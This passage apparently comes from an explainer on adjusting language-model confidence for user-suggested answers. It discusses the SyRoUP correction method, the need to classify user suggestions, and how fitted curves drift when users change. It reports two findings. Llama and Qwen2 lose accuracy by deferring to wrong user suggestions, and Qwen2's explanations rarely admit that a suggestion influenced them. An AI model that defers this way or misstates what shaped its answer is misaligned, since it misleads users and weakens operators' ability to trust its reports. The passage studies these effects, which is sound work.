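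The operator also has to know whether and how each user suggested an answer. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the suggestions, so they knew each one's category. Real users write "pretty sure it's Sydney" or hint at an answer, so a person or another model would have to classify their messages. The model's own explanation is a poor guide to whether a suggestion influenced it, since annotators found that only 1.5% of the Qwen2 explanations they read mentioned relying on one.

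The correction can also become inaccurate when the users change, because its curves are fitted to a particular group. Suppose an operator fits SyRoUP to forecasts while 75% of users' suggestions are correct. On the accuracy figures above, the model is right about 70% of the time after a suggestion, and the corrected confidence also averages about 70%. If new users are right only 25% of the time, the model's accuracy falls to about 37%, but the corrected confidence would stay at about 70% if the model's token probabilities stayed similar. Sicilia and colleagues refitted their curves for every group of users, so their results don't include this error.

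Hiding the opinion avoids this problem, since the model's accuracy would stay at about 56% with either group. An operator who adjusts for opinions has to keep checking a sample of answers and refit the curves when users change. The operator also has to fit new curves for each new model, because models differ widely in how they respond to suggestions. Wrong suggestions lowered Llama's accuracy by 45 points and Qwen2's by 21.
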